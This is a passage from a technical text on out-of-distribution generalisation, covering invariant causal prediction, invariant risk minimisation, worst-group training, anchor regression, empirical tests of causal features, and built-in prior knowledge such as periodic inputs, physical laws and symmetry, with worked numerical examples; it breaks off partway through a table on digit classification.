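The method needs labelled data from at least two environments, and variables that could plausibly be causes. The analyst need not know how the environments differ, as long as none of the differences acts directly on the target and, in the basic version, no hidden variable influences both the target and the inputs. An analyst with only one data set may split it by a variable that the target cannot affect, such as something that happened earlier. In gene-knockout data, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied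 more when researchers had knocked out other genes. Given the activity of the gene YPL273W, YMR321C showed no significant difference between the knockout data and the rest, which makes YPL273W a candidate cause.

When the method fails, it usually returns no variables. In the cows and camels example, the subset containing only the outline passes the test, but so does the empty subset, because half of the animals are cows in both countries. These two subsets have no variables in common, so the method returns none. Suppose instead that 70% of the outlines in country B look like cows, and that an outline still indicates the right label 80% of the time. Cows then make up 62% of the animals there, so the test rejects the empty subset and the method returns the outline. With a single environment, the method always returns no variables. The search also becomes slow with many variables, since 20 variables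 have about a million subsets.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching subsets makes little sense for photographs, because no single pixel is a cause of anything. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the features instead. Their method, IRM, looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that one and the same classifier $w$ on top of it is the best possible in every training environment:

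$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

where $R_e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. This problem is very hard to solve directly, so in practice they restrict $w$ to a single number, fix it at 1 and add a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

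The penalty is zero if no rescaling of the outputs would lower the loss in any environment. A classifier that predicts from the background with 90% confidence is underconfident in country A and overconfident in country B. Larger outputs would lower its loss in A and smaller ones would lower it in B, so the penalty is positive in both. The penalty is zero for a classifier that predicts from the outline with 80% confidence.

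Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The label depended on whether the digit was below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. ERM's accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test, while IRM's was 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test. A network given the digits without colour scored 73.0% on the test.

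The comparison favoured IRM because its settings were chosen by a criterion that included the test environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* and repeat the experiment with random settings. IRM still generally had a much lower test loss than ERM. But the IRM network that best met the training objective, the one a practitioner without test data would pick, did worse on the test than always predicting zero.

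They also show that the practical, linear version can differ from the original. In a two-cue problem like the one with cows and camels, two environments are enough for the original version. The linear version checks only one number per environment, so overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% in the test. Under squared loss, a predictor that uses only the digit has a loss of 0.18 everywhere. The best solution of the linear version has losses of 0.15 and 0.17 in training and 0.38 on the test, where ERM has 0.28. More training environments do not help if the colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. All three predictors name the same class for every input, so the higher test loss comes from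 the confidence of the predictions.

Having too few environments causes a more basic problem. Suppose photographs have two spurious features, brightness and greenness, which are independent given the label and have variance 1. For cows their averages are as follows, and for camels the same with the opposite sign:

| | Brightness | Greenness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Country B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
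| Country C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neither feature is stable between A and B, but their sum is, so we cannot distinguish the sum from a genuine feature using data from those two countries alone. If a classifier relied on the sum and was used in a place where both features averaged −2 for cows, it would be wrong 99.8% of the time. Training data from country C would show that the sum is not stable either.

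Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general result for Gaussian features that the input mixes linearly. Let $E$ be the number of training environments and $d_e$ the number of spurious dimensions. Apart from degenerate cases, linear IRM finds the right predictor if and only if

$$E>d_e$$

Each environment places one condition on the $d_e$ weights of a spurious combination, so with $d_e$ environments or fewer, some combination meets all the conditions. The resulting predictor also has a lower training loss than the right one, so minimizing the objective selects it. Data with 50 spurious dimensions would need 51 environments. If the input mixes the features non-linearly, even that many environments are not enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the right one on almost all the training data, nearly satisfies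 the penalty, and behaves like ERM on environments far from the training ones.

### Training for the worst group

If the modeller already knows the cue, a simpler method is available. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training examples into groups and minimise the highest loss of any group:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ R_g(f)$$

The error on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group errors, so it cannot exceed the worst of them. This guarantee holds for every shift that changes only the proportions of the groups. It requires a group label for each training example and, like worst-group accuracy, covers only the listed groups.

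For the cows and camels, combining animal and background gives four groups. Predicting from the background is always right in two groups and always wrong in the other two, while predicting from the outline is right 80% of the time in each. Worst-group training therefore chooses the outline, which remains 80% accurate in a place where nine animals in ten stand on the unexpected background. But if the modeller uses the two countries as groups, the worst error is 15% for the background and 20% for the outline, so training chooses the background. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst loss over environments amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments, so it does not select for stability.

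Another difficulty is that large networks can fit every training example. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, so minimizing the maximum group loss adds nothing. Sagawa and Hashimoto found that worst-group training failed in such networks unless they combined it with an unusually strong penalty on the weights or stopped training early. With either change, it raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

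Another way to use a known cue is to reweight the data until the cue and the label are independent. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give each example the weight $p(y)/p(y\mid z)$, where $z$ is the cue. In country A the weight is $0.5/0.95=0.53$ for an animal on its usual background and $0.5/0.05=10$ for one on the other background. After reweighting, the background agrees with the label half the time and is no longer useful by itself. Some features mix the cue with the label, though, so Puli and colleagues also require that the cue add no information about the label once the learned features are known. They prove that the resulting predictor does at least as well as one that uses no features, however the relation between cue and label changes, whereas an ordinary predictor can do worse. The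 drawback of the large weights is that a few rare photographs dominate the training.

### Anchor regression

Full stability can be more than a modeller needs. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, introduced for linear models, has a dial for it. The anchor $A$ is a variable that comes from outside the system and differs between environments, such as the region. Let $P_A$ pick out the part of the prediction error that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. The method minimises

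$$E\big[((1-P_A)(Y-Xb))^2\big]+\gamma\,E\big[(P_A(Y-Xb))^2\big]$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary least squares, and a larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between environments.

Suppose that good soil, $H$, which nobody has measured, raises yield and also leads farmers to use more fertiliser. A subsidy $A$ is high (+1) in half of the regions and low (−1) in the others. In equations, $X=A+H$ and $Y=X+H$, where $H$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of $A$. The causal effect of a unit of fertiliser is therefore 1. The prediction error is $(1-b)A+(2-b)H$, so anchor regression minimises

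$$(2-b)^2+\gamma(1-b)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b=\frac{2+\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

If the subsidy in use is $k$ times as far from its average as in training, the mean squared error is $(2-b)^2+k^2(1-b)^2$:

| Coefficient $b$ | Error with $k=1$, as in training | Error with $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (least squares, $\gamma=1$) | 0.50 | 6.50 |
| 1.25 ($\gamma=3$) | 0.63 | 2.13 |
| 1 (causal, $\gamma\to\infty$) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

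The modeller sets $\gamma=k^2$ to protect against shifts up to $k$ times as large as those in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a general version of this guarantee, which holds even if the anchor affects the target directly. In that case, however, a large $\gamma$ no longer recovers the causal coefficient.

The protection covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. When the anchor is just a label for the environment, it captures only differences in averages. The penalty therefore has no effect when environments have the same averages but differ in how much the variables spread, as in the two fertiliser regions above.

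### Do causal features predict better in practice?

These theories suggest that a model restricted to causal features should predict more reliably in new environments. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 classification tasks using tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted each task's features by hand after consulting the scientific literature. For example, in predicting diabetes, they counted education and former smoking as causal, obesity and diet as arguably causal (diabetes may also affect them), and high blood pressure as an effect. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features and tested the models on groups or places absent from the training data.

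In all 16 tasks, models using all features were more accurate than models using only causal features, in both the old and new domains. They also lost no more accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new domain. In tasks with features that the target affects, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and related methods did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. Invariant causal prediction and similar algorithms selected variables that were no better than the arguably causal set.

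Some of the causal sets contained little information, which weakens the comparison. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt classified 5 of 7,491 features as causal and 1,445 as arguably causal. They were deliberately strict and acknowledge that they may have left out real causes.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) raised a more serious objection in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many features in the causal sets had the least stable relation to the target, while many non-causal features were almost perfectly stable. Place of birth and race, for example, counted as causes of income, but their relation to income differed greatly between domains. Either they were not causes in the required sense or unmeasured variables were interfering. The condition under which theory favours causal features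 therefore did not hold in these data, so the result does not refute the theory. It still matters to practitioners, who have to choose causal features with the same imperfect knowledge.

Work presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 points to hidden common causes. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, argue that the distribution of such causes often changes between environments, and that a non-causal feature can help by carrying information about them. If soil quality differs between regions, the relation between fertiliser and yield differs too. The price of the land does not make crops grow, but it reflects the quality of the soil, so a model that includes it can be more stable than one with fertiliser alone. Using the feature sets of Nastl and Hardt, they report these accuracies (in %) in new domains:

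| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Worst-group training | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx (penalises unequal losses) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Every method does worst with only the strictly causal features. Using all features instead of just the arguably causal ones makes little difference, and three methods do slightly better with the smaller set. The results therefore support adding plausible causes and proxies more strongly than adding everything. The choice of method matters at least as much, since IRM scores about 12 points below boosted trees when both use all features.

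Nastl and Hardt cite comparisons from 2020 on images and 2023 on tabular data in which no method that uses several environments consistently beat ERM. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was still true, although ensembles, which average several networks or several stages of training, beat ERM by a wide margin. The paper's explanation is that the methods' guarantees assume many diverse environments, which benchmarks don't have. With only a few, a method that forces the representations of different environments to match may also discard information that the prediction needs.

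### When causal features win

How far a relation has to change before causal features win can be worked out in a model that Machlanski and colleagues used for a simulation:

$$y=ax+s\,(b\cdot r)+\text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ are the other features, and $s$ is 1 in training. Suppose $x$ and $r$ are independent with mean zero, and let $V$ be the variance of $b\cdot r$. With enough data, a model using all features learns $a$ and $b$, so its error in use, beyond the noise, is $(1-s)^2V$. A model using only $x$ has an extra error of $s^2V$. The causal model wins if

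$$(1-s)^2>s^2,\quad\text{that is, if } s<\tfrac12$$

The other features are therefore worth keeping as long as their relation to the target retains more than half its strength. In the simulation the relation reversed ($s=-1$), and the causal model predicted better, as expected. This result is strictly about stability rather than causation, because $r$ appears in the equation for $y$ in the same way as $x$ does.

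The fertiliser example has a similar threshold. The least-squares error is $0.25+0.25k^2$ and the causal coefficient's error is always 1, so the causal coefficient predicts better only if the subsidy moves more than $\sqrt3\approx1.7$ times as far from its average as in training. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features predict better only when the shift is strong.

If an adversary or an unforeseen event could cause a shift of any size, the causal coefficient is the only safe one. For every other $b$ the term $k^2(1-b)^2$ grows without limit. In general, the causal coefficients minimise the worst error over all interventions on the inputs:

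$$b_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_b\ \max_{Q}\ E_Q\big[(Y-Xb)^2\big]$$

where $Q$ ranges over the distributions that such interventions produce. This holds if the inputs include all the direct causes, or if the method has found the causal coefficients in spite of a hidden one, and if the mechanism itself does not change. The mechanism must also keep its form at the new values. Stability between regions shows which inputs to use, but if no region applied more than a certain dose, it does not show what happens above that dose. Vuong and colleagues accordingly assume that the training environments together cover every value of the causal factors.

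Even without an extreme shift, a prediction used to guide an intervention requires the causal coefficient, as in the earlier fertiliser example. If the agronomist sets $X=2$, the average yield here will be 2, but least squares predicts 3 because its fertiliser coefficient includes part of the effect of good soil. In tests on fields where farmers chose the dose themselves, least squares would still predict better.

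Shrinking the coefficients can sometimes reduce this error. *Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) shows that in a special model of hidden common causes, the penalties that prevent overfitting also counteract confounding, even with unlimited data. In the fertiliser example, a penalty of $\lambda b^2$ changes the coefficient from $3/2$ to $3/(2+\lambda)$, which equals the true effect, $1$, when $\lambda=1$. But cross-validation on observed fields cannot find that value, because $\lambda=0$ gives the best predictions for those fields. And if good soil had led farmers to use less fertiliser, least squares would have given too small a coefficient, and shrinking it would have increased the error. Janzing asks readers not to cite the result without mentioning its strong assumptions.

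### A rule for choosing

If the prediction will guide a change to one of the inputs, the model should be causal and supported by an experiment or by an explicit assumption about how the variables affect one another. If people might manipulate an input to influence the prediction, the model should exclude features that they can change without changing the target.

For ordinary prediction, a modeller can start with a model that uses every feature that will be available when it is used, and compare it with a causal model on environments left out of training. The modeller can then ask what could weaken each influential non-causal feature's relation to the target by more than half. If nobody can name a plausible change that would do this, the feature is worth keeping.

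If somebody can, the decision depends on how likely the change is. Take country A, where following the background is right 95% of the time, and suppose that with probability $q$ the relation reverses and this falls to 10%. The outline is right 80% of the time either way. The expected accuracies are equal when

$$0.95(1-q)+0.10\,q=0.80,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\approx0.18$$

If $q$ is below 18%, following the background is better on average. The threshold is lower if the reversal would affect all predictions at once and the user could not withstand a long run of errors. We cannot estimate $q$ from the training data, so it has to come from someone who knows how the backgrounds might change.

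## Building prior knowledge into the model

Causal knowledge helps a modeller decide which inputs to use. Someone who also knows how the target depends on those inputs can build that into the model, instead of leaving the continuation beyond the data to the fitting method's default. The knowledge can enter in six places:

| Where it enters | Example | What it assumes | If that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
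| Input representation | Replace the time by the sine and cosine of the hour | The pattern repeats every day | The model repeats a pattern that does not recur |
| Transformation of the target | Fit a straight line to the logarithm of a population | Growth continues at a constant percentage | Forecasts can be wrong by orders of magnitude |
| Model class | Use a straight line instead of a neural network | The slope stays the same | The model misses any bend outside the data |
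| Symmetry | Give a rotated image the same label | Orientation doesn't matter | The model confuses 6 with 9 |
| Physical equation | Penalise departures from a law of cooling | The law holds, with these constants | Predictions follow the wrong law |
| Short list of candidate terms | Pick a few of $1, x, x^2, x^3$ | The true formula is a short sum of listed terms | The chosen formula can diverge outside the data |

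A false assumption may do no visible harm inside the training range, because the data there often cannot choose between continuations.

### Changing the inputs or the target

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of tanh units on exact values of $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. They measured the average absolute error as a percentage of the function's average absolute value. With $x$ as its input, the network had an error of 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. An otherwise identical network that received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs had an error of 0.3% in both ranges.

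The new inputs turn extrapolation into interpolation. The test point $x=4$ becomes $(\sin 4,\cos 4)=(-0.76,-0.65)$. The point $x=4-2\pi=-2.28$, which lies inside the training window, has the same inputs, so the network has to give both points the same prediction.

This test is easy, since one of the two inputs is the answer itself. A harder one shows that the period alone is enough. Aguilar and colleagues repeated a random list of 64 labels many times and trained a transformer to name the label at each position $t$. When the network received the position as $\sin(2\pi t/64)$ and $\cos(2\pi t/64)$, it made no errors beyond the training length. With the usual encoding of position, which mixes waves of many other lengths, it was also perfect on the training range but wrong 98.4% of the time beyond it.

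Building a period into the model helps only if the target function is periodic. The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial from an earlier section nearly equals the sine inside the window but is not periodic. The network with sine and cosine inputs has an error of 99.8% outside the window when measured against that polynomial.

Transforming the target can matter even more. In another experiment, the data came from $y=x^2$ with noise of standard deviation 0.2, for $x$ between 1 and 2, and the test range ran from 2 to 10. The logarithm turns a power law into a straight line in $\log x$, and an exponential into a straight line in $x$:

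$$y=x^2\ \Rightarrow\ \log y=2\log x,\qquad\qquad y=4^{x-1}\ \Rightarrow\ \log y=(x-1)\log 4$$

Linear regression of $\log y$ on $\log x$ had an error of 3.2% in the test range. Regression of $\log y$ on $x$, which assumes exponential growth, had an error of more than 9,999%. In the training range, their errors were 1.0% and 3.2%, respectively. Comparing the training errors would have favoured the right transformation in this case, but it would have given little indication of how large the other's error would be in the test range.

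When the data came from the exponential instead, the power-law fit was wrong by 99.8%. That error looks milder only because a prediction that is far too low can't be wrong by much more than 100%. Even the correct exponential fit was wrong by 12.8%, because the effect of a small error in the growth rate increases quickly with $x$. At $x=10$, an error of 0.02 in the exponent of a power law changes the prediction by a factor of $10^{0.02}$, or about 5%. The same error in the growth rate of an exponential that starts at $x=1$ changes the prediction by a factor of $e^{0.18}$, or about 20%.

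Kepler's third law provides a case with real data. A planet at distance $a$ from a star of mass $M$ has an orbital period $T$ of

$$T=a^{1.5}M^{-0.5}$$

with $T$ in years, $a$ in astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and $M$ in solar masses. Aguilar and colleagues took 1,881 planets within 0.5 AU of their stars from NASA's archive of known exoplanets, and predicted the periods of 481 planets further out. Linear regression on the logarithms estimated the exponents as 1.493 and −0.493, and had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets. A neural network given $a$ and $M$ had an error of 6.9% on the near planets and 79.0% on the distant ones. Astronomers often calculate a planet's distance from its period by this same law, so the case is a test of extrapolation and not of discovery.

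Prior knowledge can help a model simply by identifying which differences between inputs are irrelevant to the answer. For example, hospitals stain tissue samples with slightly different colours, and these differences between hospitals are unrelated to whether a sample contains a tumour. Aguilar and colleagues trained a classifier to find tumours in images from three hospitals. The probability that it scored a random tumour image above a random normal one was 0.998 at those hospitals but 0.754 at a new one. Converting every image to the same stain colours, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised the second figure to 0.984. Simply standardising the colours of each image raised it to 0.987, so the physics of dyes was not essential.

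### Three conditions for success

A good representation helps little if the model doesn't make use of it. The power law is a straight line in $\log x$ and $\log y$, but a neural network trained on these logarithms still had an error of 83.3% in the test range, hardly better than the 85.1% of a network trained on the raw numbers. Linear regression can only continue the straight line beyond the training data, whereas the network fits the line within the data but follows its own default behavior outside it. In the exoplanet data, the logarithms also reduced the network's error only from 79.0% to 60.9%.

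The training examples also have to cover the space of transformed inputs. Aguilar and colleagues studied this with periodic functions of $d$ variables, giving the models the sine and cosine of each variable as inputs. The models needed roughly $4^d$ examples (256 for four variables and about 65,000 for eight) to predict well outside the training range.

They conclude that successful extrapolation requires three things: a representation that matches the process behind the data, a model class that can express the target in that representation, and enough data coverage to determine the model. For instance, a model that adds separate effects of three variables cannot express $\sin x_1\sin x_2\sin x_3$, however good its inputs are.

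Knowledge that is only partly right can help or harm. Waves with a frequency 10% too low fall 36 degrees further behind in every cycle, but they still reduced the model's error outside the window from 0.554 with the raw inputs to 0.258. The exact waves reduced it to 0.008. But in a task where four variables acted together, supplying the exact waves for only some of them raised the error from 0.353 with the raw inputs to between 0.503 and 0.599. The error inside the window did not show that the frequency was wrong. It was 0.004 with the wrong frequency, lower than the 0.008 with the exact waves.

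### Short lists of terms and physical equations

A modeller who knows what kinds of terms a formula may contain, but not which ones, can use a fitting method to select them. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) starts from a list of candidate terms and keeps the few that explain the data. On the exoplanets, with logarithms as inputs, its error was 2.1%, slightly lower than that of ordinary regression.

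The list of candidate terms has to include the right ones. When Aguilar and colleagues gave SINDy the raw input for the sine data, its error was 0.0% in the training window and more than 9,999% outside it. A function such as $\tanh x$ causes the same problem, because no short polynomial equals it.

Physical laws often take the form of differential equations. A physics-informed neural network includes such an equation in the penalty $\Omega$ from the first section. For a cup of coffee whose temperature $f(t)$ falls towards that of the room, $T_r$, the penalty could be the average over many times $t$ of

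$$\big(f'(t)+k\,(f(t)-T_r)\big)^2$$

The penalty needs no measured temperatures, so the modeller can apply it at times long after the last measurement, which lets the equation guide extrapolation.

A physical law built into a model will also produce wrong predictions if one of its constants is wrong. Suppose coffee at 80°C cools in a 20°C room with a rate constant of $k=0.1$ per minute. A modeller who mistakenly enters 25°C for the room can still fit the first ten minutes of measurements to within one degree by choosing $k=0.117$. After an hour the coffee is at 20.1°C, but the model predicts 25.0°C.

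A model can also learn part of the equation. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained networks on simulated images of swinging pendulums and had them predict the next 20 seconds of motion from two images. One network predicted visual features step by step. Another used the images only to estimate the starting position and velocity, then calculated the motion from a law of mechanics whose energy function it had learned. For a simple pendulum, the typical error in the angle was 0.88 radians for the first network and 0.22 radians for the second.

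Less than half of that gain came from the energy law. A model that learned the acceleration freely, with the same training labels and method of calculation, had an error of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the energy-law model in the same set of runs. The main benefit of the energy law was to reduce the drift in the simulated pendulum's energy by a factor of about 40.

A model with the correct equations but constants from the original system is only partly protected when the system changes. For a pendulum with friction, a model with mechanics built in had an acceleration error of 0.41 on the pendulum used in training and 2.74 on one with a longer rod. The model was given no information about the change in length. A network without mechanics built in had errors of about 10 on both pendulums.

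### What transformers learn from planetary orbits

Supplying a law is unnecessary if a large network can find it in the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can do this for planetary motion. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star under Newton's law of gravity and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. To make the task resemble predicting words, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had the network predict the bin. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on solar systems outside the training data.

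Under Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force, giving it the true values for 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five new samples. The five formulas all differed, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not involve distance. A comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly gave the correct law in every sample.

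In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified the bins as a cause. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the network of Vafa and colleagues, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from these lists had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A network that encodes positions this imprecisely cannot accurately compute the distances on which gravity depends.

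Liu and colleagues therefore gave smaller transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and trained them on simulated elliptical orbits around a fixed sun. But small errors then accumulated when the network used its own predictions as inputs to forecast many steps ahead, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the past positions during training made the network robust to such errors. At every training set size tested, the network with the best noise level forecast more accurately than networks that used bins.

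The remaining change was to shorten the network's memory. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one:

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+\Delta t^2\,a(r_t),\qquad a(r)=-\frac{GM\,r}{|r|^3}$$

where $a$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $GM$ the strength of the sun's pull. Take a circular orbit of radius 1 with $GM=1$ and $\Delta t=0.2$. If the planet is now at $(1,0)$ and was last at $(0.9801,-0.1987)$, the formula gives $(0.9799,\,0.1987)$, and the true next position is $(0.9801,\,0.1987)$.

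Liu and colleagues tested which quantities a linear formula could recover from the networks' internal activity:

| Positions the network can use | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network represented the force, as Newton's method requires, when it was given two past positions. When it was given a hundred, it represented the size and orientation of the ellipse, as if it were fitting Kepler's curve to those positions and predicting the next point along it. Using more positions made the forecasts more accurate because noise has less effect on a fit to many points.

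An $R^2$ of 0.999 is weaker evidence for a Newtonian model than it appears. By the formula above, the acceleration is nearly a weighted sum of three successive positions, so the force components can be recovered almost directly from a network that predicts the next position well from the last two. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method finds only quantities the researcher already knows to look for. They speculate that a force-based model would predict better in radically new situations.

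Christou and colleagues kept the bins and the long memory, and added prior knowledge in other ways. During training, their transformer also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. With this extra task, its mean squared error in position over 128 future steps fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU². The error without the task varied greatly between training runs, and part of the gain came from extra information, because calculating angular momentum requires velocities and masses. When both networks received these as inputs, the error was 0.23 without the task and 0.14 with it, and the network with the task did better in only three of five runs.

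When the test of forces was repeated, networks that worked with positions relative to the star, and had an extra training task about how each planet's representation changes over time, predicted the direction of the force better. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement on average, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.54 in a single training run. The network still had not learned Newton's law.

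These studies show that 20 billion tokens of data and near-perfect predictions did not lead this network to apply Newton's law. They do not show that greater scale could never do so. In a small experiment with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the map improved steadily with the number of training tokens $D$ and got worse with the number of bins $V$:

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

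Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, however, the improvement slowed markedly as the data grew towards 100 million tokens. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped greatly, so improving the representation was far more efficient than adding data in this task.

Scale also cannot help when the data fit several laws. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. If both have strength 1 at radius 1, they produce the same circular orbit there, so watching it for longer cannot distinguish them. Releasing an object from rest at radius 2 would, because its initial acceleration is 0.25 under gravity and 2 under the spring force. After 0.4 time units, the two predicted positions differ by 0.138. With measurement noise of 0.1, the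 bound from the section on what data can settle implies that 12 such releases identify the right force with 99% probability.

The network of Vafa and colleagues failed because of its inductive bias. Its training data did distinguish gravity from a spring force, because they contained elongated orbits of many sizes. A planet's elliptical orbit has the star at one focus, whereas a spring force would put it at the centre.

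### How a correct symmetry reduces the data needed

Christou and colleagues improved their orbit forecasts most by building rotational symmetry into the model. They added a component that calculates a planet's next step from its position and motion relative to the other bodies, so that if the whole system rotates, the proposed step rotates with it. The error was 0.06 AU², compared with 0.20 AU² for a network that used relative coordinates alone.

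A model is invariant under a transformation if transforming the input leaves the prediction unchanged, and equivariant if the prediction transforms in a corresponding way, as the planet's step does. The modeller's assumed transformations form a group $G$. A set of inputs that these transformations turn into one another is called an orbit (unrelated to a planet's orbit). An invariant model makes the same prediction for every input in an orbit.

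Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculate how much this saves for kernel regression, a relative of the Gaussian process. With $n$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2V}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}$$

where $s$ measures the smoothness of the target, and $V$ and $d$ are the volume and dimension of the input space after merging each orbit into one point. A finite group with $|G|$ members divides $V$ by $|G|$, so each example is worth $|G|$ examples. If an image's label is the same in four orientations, for instance, 1,000 images do the work of 4,000.

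A continuous symmetry can also lower the dimension. Suppose $s=2$ and a quantity on the Earth's surface depends only on latitude. Building this symmetry into the model reduces the dimension from two to one and raises the exponent from $2/3$ to $4/5$. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about 18 times as many measurements instead of 32.

The evidence is less exact for neural networks. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, trained small networks to classify points in a ring divided into alternating sectors, a pattern that looks the same after a rotation by one twelfth of a turn. A network that averaged its output over the twelve rotations reached 80% accuracy with 400 examples, while an ordinary network needed 6,400. The ratio of 16 is close to the theoretical 12, but the measurement was coarse because each training set Adly tried was twice as large as the one before.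 A repeat with more closely spaced sizes was inconclusive.

A modeller can also teach a symmetry through data augmentation, which means adding transformed copies of the training data. In Adly's experiment, augmentation alone failed to reach the target, but a network that also averaged its predictions over the rotations in use matched the built-in symmetry exactly.

Researchers disagree about whether large models still need built-in symmetry. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a trend away from building it into models of molecules and materials, where data augmentation performs about as well, is simpler and takes less compute. The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, a protein structure prediction system that dropped the symmetry constraints of AlphaFold 2.

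Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found the opposite when they trained networks on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and forces. As computation increased, errors fell faster in networks with built-in rotational symmetry, so their advantage grew. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not have the same effect. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) reports that a network trained with data augmentation sometimes beat its symmetric counterpart on small training sets, although the symmetric one improved faster as data increased. These comparisons don't establish which approach is better for all tasks, and they mostly measure accuracy on molecules similar to those in training.

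### How a wrong symmetry limits accuracy

If two inputs in the same orbit have different correct labels, an invariant classifier must get at least one of them wrong. More data cannot help, because the model is unable to express the right answer. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) gives a ceiling on the accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}\ \le\ \sum_p c_p\,p$$

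Here $p$ is the share of an orbit that has the orbit's most common label, and $c_p$ is the fraction of inputs in orbits with that share. For example, a classifier that ignores rotations might be used on printed digits, all equally common. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so $p=0.5$ for those two digits. The other eight cause no conflict, so they have $p=1$. The highest accuracy the classifier can reach is therefore $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.5=90\%$.

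*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2023) extends the result to inputs that are not equally likely. In one example, the assumed symmetry swaps two inputs that have different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. An invariant classifier does best by giving both inputs the label of the more likely one, so its error is at least 0.3. For numerical targets, the minimum squared error is the variance of the target within each orbit, averaged over the orbits. For example, if the true values at $x=-2$ and $x=2$ are 1 and 5, and both inputs are equally likely, a model that ignores the sign does best by predicting 3, with a squared error of 4.

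Wang and colleagues tested the ceiling on printed digits in many fonts, using a network invariant to quarter turns and mirror images:

| Network | All digits | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 96.6% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
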